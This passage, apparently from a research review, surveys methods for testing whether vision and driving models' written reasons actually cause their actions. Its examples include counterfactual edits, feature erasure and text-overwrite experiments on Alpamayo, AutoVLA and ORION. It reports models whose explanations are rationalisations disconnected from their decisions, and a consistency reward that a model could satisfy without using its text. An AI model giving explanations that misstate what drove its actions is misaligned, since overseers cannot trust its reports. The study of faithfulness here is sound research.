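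The list of valid pairs is also lenient. Each of the six reasons about neighbouring lanes, such as "no lane on the right", is valid with three of the four actions, including both "move forward" and "stop". These reasons account for 18 of the 33 valid pairs.

Some of the agreement between this model's actions and reasons is built in, because the reason head receives the four action probabilities. When trained alone, the reason head had an F1 score of 0.607 with the annotators' actions as input and 0.542 with actions predicted by a separate network. Having the right action evidently helps a network predict the annotators' reasons. The researchers present heat maps as support, but each map combines the action and reason outputs with equal weight. A map could look just as convincing if the action depended on one highlighted region and the reason on another.

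The paper helps explain the odd label counts in BDD-OIA. It lists 5,381 for cars as obstacles and only 233 for riders, so the older list probably attached some numbers to the wrong reasons.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) compare explanations with the image instead of with labels in *Believing without Seeing*. They turn each explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, have a vision-language model answer them, and score the explanation by the share of "yes" answers. In one example, a model said a photograph was taken at noon and cited shadows that didn't support this. Its explanation scored 0.50. A second score measures how much the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon", the correct answer, with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. The score was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57.

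People who couldn't see the images were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging the model's answers when they saw the product of the two scores. That would be useful to a blind person relying on such a model. But neither score would change if a different model had written the same explanation, so the scores can't show what produced the answer.

### Do they break down together?

Association tests look for signs that a model's answer and explanation come from related calculations. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) ran two such tests on T5, a language model they had trained to give an answer and an explanation together. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, for example, the model answered "have fun" and explained that this was the only thing they were trying to do.

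In the first test, they added more and more random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answers became unreliable while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly linked. They measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped a separate model find the right answer:

quality = accuracy with the question and the explanation − accuracy with the question alone.

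On the dataset with the hamburger question, the answers got worse fastest as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and the explanations reached their lowest quality at 20. At that level, the model's explanation for the hamburger question was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Two other datasets gave similar results.

The second test checked whether the same words mattered to both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked the input words by their effect on the answer, masked the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. They also did the reverse, masking the words that mattered most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. Both kinds of masking lowered these scores more than masking random words did.

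Wiegreffe and colleagues stress that these properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network that stops for brake lights but gives a red traffic light as its reason would probably pass the noise test, because heavy noise would hide both kinds of lamp. The masking test is more specific, but a model can pass it even if the words important to its answer only partly overlap with those important to its explanation. The test also requires retraining, so it partly measures what a new model can learn from the remaining words. T5 writes its answer before its explanation, so the two could be associated only because the explanation follows from the answer.

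### Changing the cited evidence

Editing the image can show whether the decision changes when the cited evidence changes. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. The model first answers a question about an image and explains its answer. A language model picks out a visual feature that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes that feature, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green. The vision-language model then answers and explains again.

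A language model acting as judge gives the new answer 1 if it fits the edit and 0 if it does not, and scores the new explanation in the same way. The consistency score is

consistency = answer score × explanation score,

so the model gets credit only if both are right. On 120 pairs of images and questions, the average ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when a different language model chose the features and judged the results. That difference is half as large as the gap between the best and worst models.

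An edit that changes more than intended can invalidate the test. For example, an editor that turns the traffic light green may also remove the brake lights below it, and any change in the model's answer would then be wrongly attributed to the traffic light. To catch such errors, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, outline the intended region and compare the images before and after the edit. More than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the region must change, and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it. Two people who checked 128 edits agreed with the automatic verdict 89.8 and 95.3 per cent of the time. However, an edit that removes the brake lights could still pass, because they can fill less than 30 per cent of the area outside the region.

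Redundant evidence causes a different problem, because a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still answer "car" when the headlights are gone. The 2025 version required the output to change whenever someone altered a feature that the explanation had called decisive. The 2026 version allows an unchanged answer if the rest of the image supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights.

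This rule correctly passes the model that recognises cars, but it also passes the network that stops for brake lights and gives a red light as its reason. If an edit turns the light green, "stop" is still correct because the cars ahead are still queuing. If the network now explains that the cars ahead have stopped, it gets full marks, although its first explanation was unfaithful. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their test considers whether the edited scene supports the answer, not what happens inside the model, so a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

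Even so, the models often failed. The 2026 test has 300 pairs of images and questions, 80 of them about driving. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best, scoring 0.600 overall and 0.651 on driving, while the other five models scored between 0.472 and 0.648 on driving. None of these models is among the newest, so current ones may do better. The models updated their answers more reliably than their explanations, which sometimes still cited things that were no longer there. The automatic scores seem sound, since they matched the human verdict in 83 of the 88 cases where two annotators agreed.

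A model can also fail the test because it perceives images poorly. In a small additional experiment with 48 driving images, a model counted the wheel axles of vehicles correctly 69.0 per cent of the time in the originals and 34.5 per cent of the time after edits. A model that doesn't detect an edit will repeat its old answer and explanation, whether or not the explanation was faithful.

### Erasing features inside the network

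Working inside the network avoids editing the image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with five language models. Each model answered a question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features active at the answer each time. They then subtracted the features common to both runs from the direct run and measured

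Δp = probability of the answer before − probability of the answer after.

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60. Any damage to a network might lower the probability, so one control removed an equal number of random features that were active in only one run, and another matched the total size of the change. These controls had almost no effect, while removing the shared features had a large one.

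They also found that overlap is a poor predictor of causal effect. When the overlap between the features used in the two runs was above average, Δp was above average only 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. This is a good reason not to rely on association tests alone.

Δp is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness because the shared features may include some that any answer needs, such as one indicating that the next word should be a letter from A to D. Erasing that feature would lower the probability of the answer, but the feature is not a reason for choosing it. The researchers also found that some shared features with a large effect did not appear in the written reasoning.

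### Do the tests themselves work?

No one knows a network's true reasons, so a test's results can't be checked against them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all current measures as proxies and recommends using several. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that the proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results for different tasks and models. One way to check a measure is to alter a model in a way that should raise or lower its faithfulness, then see whether the measure changes accordingly.

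Ambsdorf tested faithfulness in e-UG, a system in which one module answers a question about an image and a second module explains the answer. The second module receives the first one's internal features, along with the question and answer as text. Because it could make up a plausible reason from the text alone, Ambsdorf expected the explanations to become more faithful without the text and less faithful without the features.

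Ambsdorf's main measure calculates how much each part of the input mattered to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two lists of importance values:

score = (1 + cosine similarity) / 2.

A score of 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0.5 means the two lists are unrelated. Ambsdorf calculated the score separately for words and images on two datasets.

| What the explaining module received | e-SNLI-VE, words | e-SNLI-VE, image | VQA-X, words | VQA-X, image |
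|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| Features and answer | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.414 |
| Features and question | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.562 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.546 |
| Question and answer only | 0.450 | – | 0.599 | – |

Only the first column of scores follows the expected pattern. For words in VQA-X, removing text lowered the score, and the version without any features beat every version that had lost some text. The image scores on e-SNLI-VE stayed near 0.5 whatever Ambsdorf removed. Two other measures test how the answer changes when the inputs that mattered most to the explanation are kept or deleted. Neither correlated with the first measure. For words, the version without features even scored best on one of them in both datasets.

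Comparing the explanations with human-written ones using METEOR, a measure of text overlap, didn't reveal the missing connection either. The version without features scored 19.15 on e-SNLI-VE, against 19.24 for the full system. On VQA-X it scored higher than the full system, with 21.63 against 20.56.

The measures may not be the only problem. Ambsdorf assumed that removing the text would make the model more faithful, but the explaining module might have learned another way to guess a plausible reason, especially on VQA-X, the smaller dataset.

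Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to remove this uncertainty by changing what a language model treats as true. For example, they made one copy of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A measure passes if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Random scores would pass half the time.

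None of the seven measures tested on four tasks with two models beat chance in every comparison. The most reliable one rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Another measure inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. It passed 0 per cent of the time.

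That zero is less damning than it looks, because a yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. Measures that recorded how far the answer's probability moved did much better. On the fact-checking task with Qwen 2.5, a measure that replaces the reasoning with dots passed 0.8 per cent of the time in its yes-or-no version and 82.4 per cent when it used probabilities. With Gemma 2, however, the probability version passed only 28.0 per cent of the time, so a measure that works on one model may fail on another.

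The benchmark also has weaknesses. On a task about analogies between cities and countries, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half the pairs. The edits may not have changed the models' reasoning as intended.

### A protocol for two heads

One can combine these methods to test a two-head driving classifier such as Xu and colleagues' network, using images for which it outputs "stop" and "the traffic light is red". The test measures how much the network's raw score for "stop" changes, because even a large change may not flip the decision. Overwriting the stated reason is a sensible test for some driving VLAs, but not for this network, because its action head never reads the reason.

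| Step | Matched control | Result that counts against faithfulness | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the red light green, with and without brake lights ahead | Recolour a shop sign of similar size | The "stop" score moves no more than with the control, in either case | The edit may have changed something else |
| Erase the internal direction for "red light" | Erase random directions by the same amount | The "stop" score falls no more than with the controls | The direction may also represent brake lights |
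| Cut the light's influence along each path in turn | Do the same with the shop sign | No cut lowers the "stop" score more than its control does | Other cues may have contributed as well |

The first step requires four versions of each image. Here are invented "stop" scores for two networks, where a score above 0 means the car stops. Suppose recolouring the shop sign changes the score by about 0.2.

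| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, brake lights on | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Green light, brake lights on | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Red light, brake lights off | −1.0 | 2.7 |
| Green light, brake lights off | −1.2 | −2.0 |

In network A, the traffic light changes the score by only 0.2 whether or not the brake lights are on, no more than the shop sign does, so the stated reason is unfaithful. In network B, the traffic light also seems irrelevant while the brake lights are on, but it changes the score by 4.7 when they are off. Either cue is enough to stop the car in network B, so "the traffic light is red" is an incomplete reason but not a false one. Someone who tested only the first two images could not tell the networks apart.

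The score for the reason "the traffic light is red" should also fall when an edit turns the light green. If it doesn't, either the edit failed or the reason head was responding to something other than the light.

For the second step, let *h* be the list of shared features that both heads receive, and let *w* be the direction in which the red-light score rises. Replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w*·*h* − m) / (*w*·*w*)] *w*,

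where m is the average of *w*·*h* over images with a green light. The red-light score then falls to its usual level for a green light, and the features change in no other direction. If the action head is a single layer with weights *v*, its "stop" score changes by

−[(*w*·*h* − m) / (*w*·*w*)] (*v*·*w*).

Suppose there are only two features, one for red traffic lights and one for brake lights, in that order, with *h* = (1, 1), *w* = (2, 0) and *m* = 0. An action head that uses only traffic lights, with *v* = (3, 0), loses (2/4) × 6 = 3 points. One that uses only brake lights, with *v* = (0, 3), loses nothing because *v*·*w* = 0.

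But the reason head may also have learned to use brake lights a little, so that *w* = (2, 1). Erasing this direction lowers the second action head's "stop" score by (3/5) × 3 = 1.8, even though that head ignores the traffic light, so the model wrongly passes the test. Adding images of queues at green lights makes this less likely, as with the linear probes described earlier. If the heads have several layers, the formula is no longer exact, and one has to run the altered features through the network.

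The third step is to find the path by which the traffic light influences the action. In Xu and colleagues' network, information about the light can reach the action head through the selected objects or through the global summary of the scene. One can run the network on the original image and on the copy with a green light, then insert features from the second run into the first, starting with only the object features and then only the global summary. An effect through the summary alone would suggest that the network responded to the general look of a junction with a red light and not to the light as a separate object. Replacing both at once is also useful, because either path may make up for the loss of the other.

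In InAction, if the car still stopped when the explanation path was held at its average value, but did not stop when the visual path was held at its average, that would be evidence against the faithfulness of the displayed reason.

The protocol needs testing on networks whose reasons are known. One network's action head could receive features from a copy of the image with every traffic light painted out. The light then cannot affect the action, so the explanation "the traffic light is red" must be unfaithful. A second network's action head would receive features from a copy with the brake lights and waiting cars painted out instead, so it would have to rely on the traffic light at a red junction. If the protocol doesn't distinguish these two networks, its results on a real one are weak evidence.

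## Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

A driving VLA usually writes its reason before it outputs a path, so researchers can edit the text and check whether the path changes.

### From images to text to path

A driving VLA typically receives images from several cameras, the car's recent speed and positions, and often a navigation instruction. From these it writes something like "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". It then outputs a path as a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. The path can depend on the text heavily, slightly or not at all. Tang and colleagues point out that going straight from images to a path is easier to learn than writing reasoning and then following it. A model rewarded only for its path therefore tends to ignore its reasoning.

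How the text can influence the path depends on the model's design. AutoVLA generates its path the way it generates text, choosing one short movement at a time from a fixed set, so each movement can depend on every earlier word. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate network then generates the path from the language model's stored calculations about the images and the sentence. ORION answers several questions about the scene, then condenses its internal features into one list of numbers. Another network generates the path from that list, without receiving the words themselves.

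*ORION* (2025), which introduced this last model, reports that the path follows the reasoning, but its only evidence is example scenes in which the two match.

### Planning without reasons or images

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained planners with and without reasoning to test whether reasoning helped. They made 50,000 training samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each sample has camera images and text giving the car's speed, its positions over the past three seconds and a point further along its route. The target output is reasoning followed by the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after being given that path, with instructions not to mention that it had been given the future path, so these reasons are rationalisations, like the annotators' explanations in earlier driving datasets.

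The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. The open-loop score compares the model's planned path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score rates the model's driving in a simulation where other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Version | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Average path error |
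|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.38 | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.60 | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.54 | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| With reasoning, but no past motion | 87.93 | 82.82 | 0.78 m |
| With reasoning, but no past motion or current speed | 81.32 | 57.70 | 2.04 m |
| With reasoning, but no motion or navigation inputs | 79.19 | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

The version without images can't detect a traffic light, a pedestrian or another car, yet it planned as well as the others. This is probably because the car's recent motion reveals much of what the driver is about to do. For example, a car approaching a red light is usually already slowing down.

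In one of the published samples, simple extrapolation comes close to predicting where the driver went. The car is moving forwards at 3.71 metres per second on a left-hand curve, and its leftward speed has been increasing by about 0.39 metres per second each second. If both trends continue for three seconds, the car will end up 11.1 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left. The driver actually ended up 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left, so the extrapolation is off by only 1.4 metres. The open-loop score allows an average error of up to 8 metres.

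Song and colleagues also changed what the fully trained model received while driving. The closed-loop score was 92.27 when they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, and 92.17 when they replaced the decision at the end of the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

These two results are weaker evidence than they seem. The scores measure how well the car drives, not how far its path moved after the change. The limits are so generous that a path could shift by a metre or two without losing points. The researchers also left the rest of the reasoning in place, including its description of the scene.

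Changing the motion inputs had a much clearer effect. Song and colleagues added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. In 300 scenes, this moved the end of the path by an average of 5.89 metres, about twice as far as it would have carried the car. They also swapped left and right in the past positions. The planned manoeuvre changed sides too, but the text still justified the original direction in every output they inspected. The path evidently followed the false history rather than the reason written just before it.

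They also measured the model's attention while it wrote the path. In the last layer, 27 per cent went to the motion and navigation inputs, 19 per cent to the reasoning and less than 2 per cent to the images. The reasoning may still have had no influence on the path, even though it received 19 per cent of the attention, because attention is a poor guide to influence, as Selvaraju and colleagues found for models that answer questions about images.

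To test whether the model ignored its reasoning because it had learned to reason and plan at the same time, Song and colleagues trained another version first to write reasoning and then to plan from its own text. Its closed-loop score fell from 91.45 with all inputs to 74.62 without the motion and navigation inputs, so it depended on them just as heavily.

### Editing the reason in a finished model

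Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing models trained with and without reasoning shows whether reasoning improves planning, but not whether a given model's path depends on the reasoning it wrote. This criticism is fair for the first table, although the swapped decisions did test a single model. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four released driving VLAs, kept everything else the same and measured how far the path moved.

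A path may move because the wording has changed, even if the meaning has not. They therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase of its own reasoning, and calculated

effect = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after the paraphrase.

The distance is the average gap between matching waypoints on the old and new paths. To compare models, they divided the effect by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For example, if changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves a path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 and blank cameras move it by 3, the effect is 0.9 minus 0.3, or 0.6 metres, which is 20 per cent of the 3 metres.

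They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
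| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its meaning did. Replacing ORION's written decision with a contradictory one changed its path no more than paraphrasing the decision did. During training, some text always came before the path, so removing it probably affects the path regardless of what the text said.

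Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the sentence's meaning. All three changes to its stated decision moved the path by 14 to 19 per cent of the camera effect, while deleting the sentence had no more effect than rewording it. The sentence seems redundant in most scenes, because the model can find much the same path without it. But a sentence that contradicts the scene can still change the path, which an experiment that only deleted the text would have missed.

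Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak, but that depends on the scale. Blanking the cameras leaves the car unable to detect the road, so even a fifth of that effect can matter. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, enough to take a car well out of its position in the lane. But the distance doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for, since a car told to nudge right might only have slowed down.

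In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's plan changes in the direction its text implies. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 new sentences on an empty road in the driving simulator CARLA. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the sentence about a car, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own text. As a control, they reinserted the model's own sentences through the same procedure, and the planned paths stayed exactly the same.

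The path therefore moved in the direction the text implied. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects are probably upper limits, because Alpamayo learned from real video and may rely more on text when the images come from an unfamiliar simulator.

### Agreement and dependence

In scenes where a model's unedited text named a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues also checked which side the path ended on. The table compares these results with the largest effect of any change to the decision.

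| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Largest effect of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) | 8% of camera effect |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

The models whose text and path agree least are also the ones whose paths change most when the decision is changed. Both can be true because how well a path matches the text is separate from how much it depends on the decision.

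AutoVLA's text and path may agree because both follow the driving instruction it receives. The instruction "turn left" could lead the model both to write "turn left" and to plan a left turn. In that case, the text would correctly describe where the car was going but not explain why. If someone changed the written decision to "turn right", the car would still turn left because the instruction would be the same.

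Conversely, a path can contradict the text even when the text influenced it, if other inputs had more influence. Suppose the sentence "nudge right" shifts a path half a metre to the right, while the images and recent motion shift it two metres to the left. The car ends up a metre and a half to the left, but without the sentence it would have ended up two metres to the left.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast with different models and measures. They compared the text with the car's actual change in speed as it approached pedestrians, stopped cars, traffic lights and stop signs. ORION's text and action agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation and distance. They then inserted a text that had made ORION brake at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429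 metres, and repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's text can therefore strongly affect its planned path, but apparently not through what the text means.

Alpamayo-1.5's driving matched its text much less often on this measure, in only 13 per cent of cases at medium range from a stopped car blocking its lane. Timing explains part of the mismatch. The car had braked early and was already crawling at a steady speed while its text still called for slowing down, which counted as a mismatch.

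Agreement can also be poor in models that nobody has yet tested for dependence. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that the written decisions of another driving VLA, MindDrive, contradict its planned path in the vast majority of frames on a standard simulator test. A passenger could not rely on this text even as a description of what the car will do.

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for their strict form of faithfulness. They also distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful. In 200 scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The path often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not a sign of better reasons.

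### Is the end of the path a fair test?

Manalu and colleagues judged whether a path went left or right by where it ended. This works for a turn at a junction, but it can fail for a small move on a curved road.

If a road bends with a radius of *R* metres, a car that stays in its lane for *d* metres ends up about *d*²/(2*R*) metres to one side of the line it was originally facing along. At 10 metres per second, one of Alpamayo's 6.4-second paths covers 64 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, that puts the car 64²/1,000 ≈ 4.1 metres to one side, even if it stays in the middle of its lane. If the road bends right and the car nudges one metre to the left, it still ends about three metres to the right, which the endpoint test would count as a contradiction.

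*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from Alpamayo-1.5. The model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Its path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading, because the lane bent to the right.

Yu and colleagues had people judge 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo-1.5. They counted a text as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense, as 100 of them did. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of those 100 pairs. That is a much higher share than Manalu and colleagues' 71 of 155, but the samples differ. Yu and colleagues left out the unreliable texts and included lane keeping and changes of speed, which may be easier to match than a nudge.

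They also measured how much lane information helps a language model judge consistency. Given only the path's coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs as inconsistent. Adding the path's position relative to the lane reduced this to four. Across the four judging models, the lane information corrected mistakes on 21 different pairs. For 16 of these, measuring sideways movement from the lane instead of the car's initial heading changed the result by at least a metre.

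The endpoint test therefore probably makes Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is, but bends in the road may not explain the whole result. If left and right bends were equally common whatever the text said, they would roughly cancel out, and paths with "left" in the text should still end further left on average. But the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart. Either many of the stated moves didn't happen, or the car had already returned to the middle of the lane by the end of the path, as it normally would after passing an obstacle. Measuring the largest sideways movement within the lane would help distinguish these two explanations.

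The endpoint test also suits AutoVLA better. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were full turns. Part of the gap between 93 and 46 per cent may therefore come from comparing turns with nudges. The finding that Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to changes in meaning doesn't depend on this test.

People's judgements of whether a path matches its text can still be useful for safety. In Yu and colleagues' sample, seven of the 26 paths that didn't match a reliable text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A mismatch can be a sign that something is wrong with a path, even if the text didn't influence the path.

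### Can a model reason correctly and still drive the same way?

*CausalDriveBench* compares models' answers to questions about causes with how they plan. It has 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the green light had been red. Other questions test whether a model recognises that something visible, like a parked car off to the side, has no influence. The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths showing how the car should have moved under a changed condition.

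The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general models that process images and text. The best, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing. Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation (−0.1) with error in the ordinary driving path. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

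This correlation is across models, so it can't show whether any one model uses its own reasoning. In a more direct test, each model received a changed condition in words and had to produce a new path. ORION's path stayed almost the same 98.7 per cent of the time, RecogDrive's 89.0 per cent and Alpamayo-1.5's 34.0 per cent. WiseAD did best, changing its path appropriately 48.7 per cent of the time, although it had answered only 39.4 per cent of the questions correctly.

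An unchanged path is not necessarily a fault here, because the images still showed the original scene and a car should arguably rely on its cameras over a statement that a green light is red. The changed condition also came from the question, not the model's own reasoning. Most of the reference paths (791 of 1,000) concern what the car would have done in the past, which planners do not normally have to work out.

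The researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five texts that called for incompatible actions, including an emergency stop and turns to either side, and the model's path didn't noticeably change. This contradicts both Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, who found that changing the text does change the same model's path.

The negative result comes from one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, while the other two studies used hundreds of scenes or time steps. Replacing the text had no effect on the path even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion, which is surprising because the model then had almost nothing else to depend on. This could be because the replacement text never reached the part of the model that generates the path. The test is therefore not enough evidence, at least for Alpamayo-1.5, for the benchmark's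 broader conclusion that driving VLAs produce text alongside the path and not as a step towards it.

### Why does one study find that images hardly matter?

Song and colleagues' planners performed as well without images as with them, but in Manalu and colleagues' study, blanking the cameras moved the paths by an average of 2.4 to 3.3 metres. These results are compatible because the studies used different models and inputs and measured different things.

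Song and colleagues trained their own planners on text that gave the car's speed, its past positions and where to go next. These inputs are nearly sufficient for predicting a path three seconds ahead, which is all the planners had to do. Alpamayo predicts 6.4 seconds ahead. In that time, a car may reach a bend or a queue that can't be predicted from its past motion, so a planner has more to gain from the images.

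The interventions also differed. A planner trained without images learns to plan without them, whereas Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of models trained with images. Blank images are unlike anything in those models' training, so part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of useful information. Song and colleagues swapped in images that were wrong for the scene but otherwise normal.

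The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Manalu and colleagues recorded every change in the path, whether it made the path better or worse. Song and colleagues' swap test recorded only changes in a driving score, and an average shift of 3 metres is well within the 8 metres that the open-loop score allows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their planner without images also had an average error of just 0.32 metres.

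Other evidence suggests that released models use what they detect. Manalu and colleagues edited out the object that a model's text had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated move changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such failures but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

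## Can training or design tie the decision to the stated reason?

A driving VLA can learn to write sensible text and plan good paths without using the text to plan the path. Developers have tried to prevent this by rewarding agreement between text and path, and by building planners that have to use the stated decision. They can also leave the model unchanged and compare each plan with its text before the car follows it.

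### Rewarding agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that learns first from example texts and paths, then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

Part of the score is a consistency reward. One program converts the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and a second program looks for the intended movements in the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the second program can't interpret the text. A large reasoning model provides a separate reward by comparing the text with a reference text and grading it from 0 to 5.

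NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Text grade | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for text and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for text, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

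Rewarding only the text improved the text's grade, but the path then matched the text less often. Training a model to give better-sounding reasons may therefore weaken the connection between those reasons and the driving. The consistency reward more than reversed the drop in how often the path and text matched.

But a model can get this reward by fitting its text to a path that other inputs have already determined. Suppose that, in one scene, the images and recent motion send the path left 90 per cent of the time and right otherwise, regardless of the text. If the model writes "nudge left" 60 per cent of the time, independently of the path, the two agree in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of outputs. If it learns to write "nudge left" every time, agreement rises to 90 per cent. The path still doesn't depend on the text, so changing the words to "nudge right" wouldn't change the path.

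NVIDIA's test probably involved more than this. When the researchers added the consistency reward, the path error fell from 2.19 to 1.92 metres while the text grade stayed at 4.5, so the paths must have changed too. They may have moved towards the text because the model began to use it, or because text and path came to depend on the same features of the scene. Overwriting the text would distinguish these explanations, but the results above only measure whether text and path agree.

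It is also unclear how well the training carries over to actual driving. During training, the language model writes the path as a series of symbols, so reinforcement learning can adjust the text and the path together. On the road, a separate network generates the path and can use the images and past motion as well as the text.

The rule behind the reward may be unreliable too. Yu and colleagues rebuilt it from NVIDIA's description and applied it to 100 Alpamayo-1.5 outputs that people had already judged. It accepted 17 of the 26 paths that didn't match their text and rejected 13 of the 74 that did. Their version may differ from NVIDIA's, but a reward based on a rule with errors like these would often go to the wrong output.

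### Which released models had this training?

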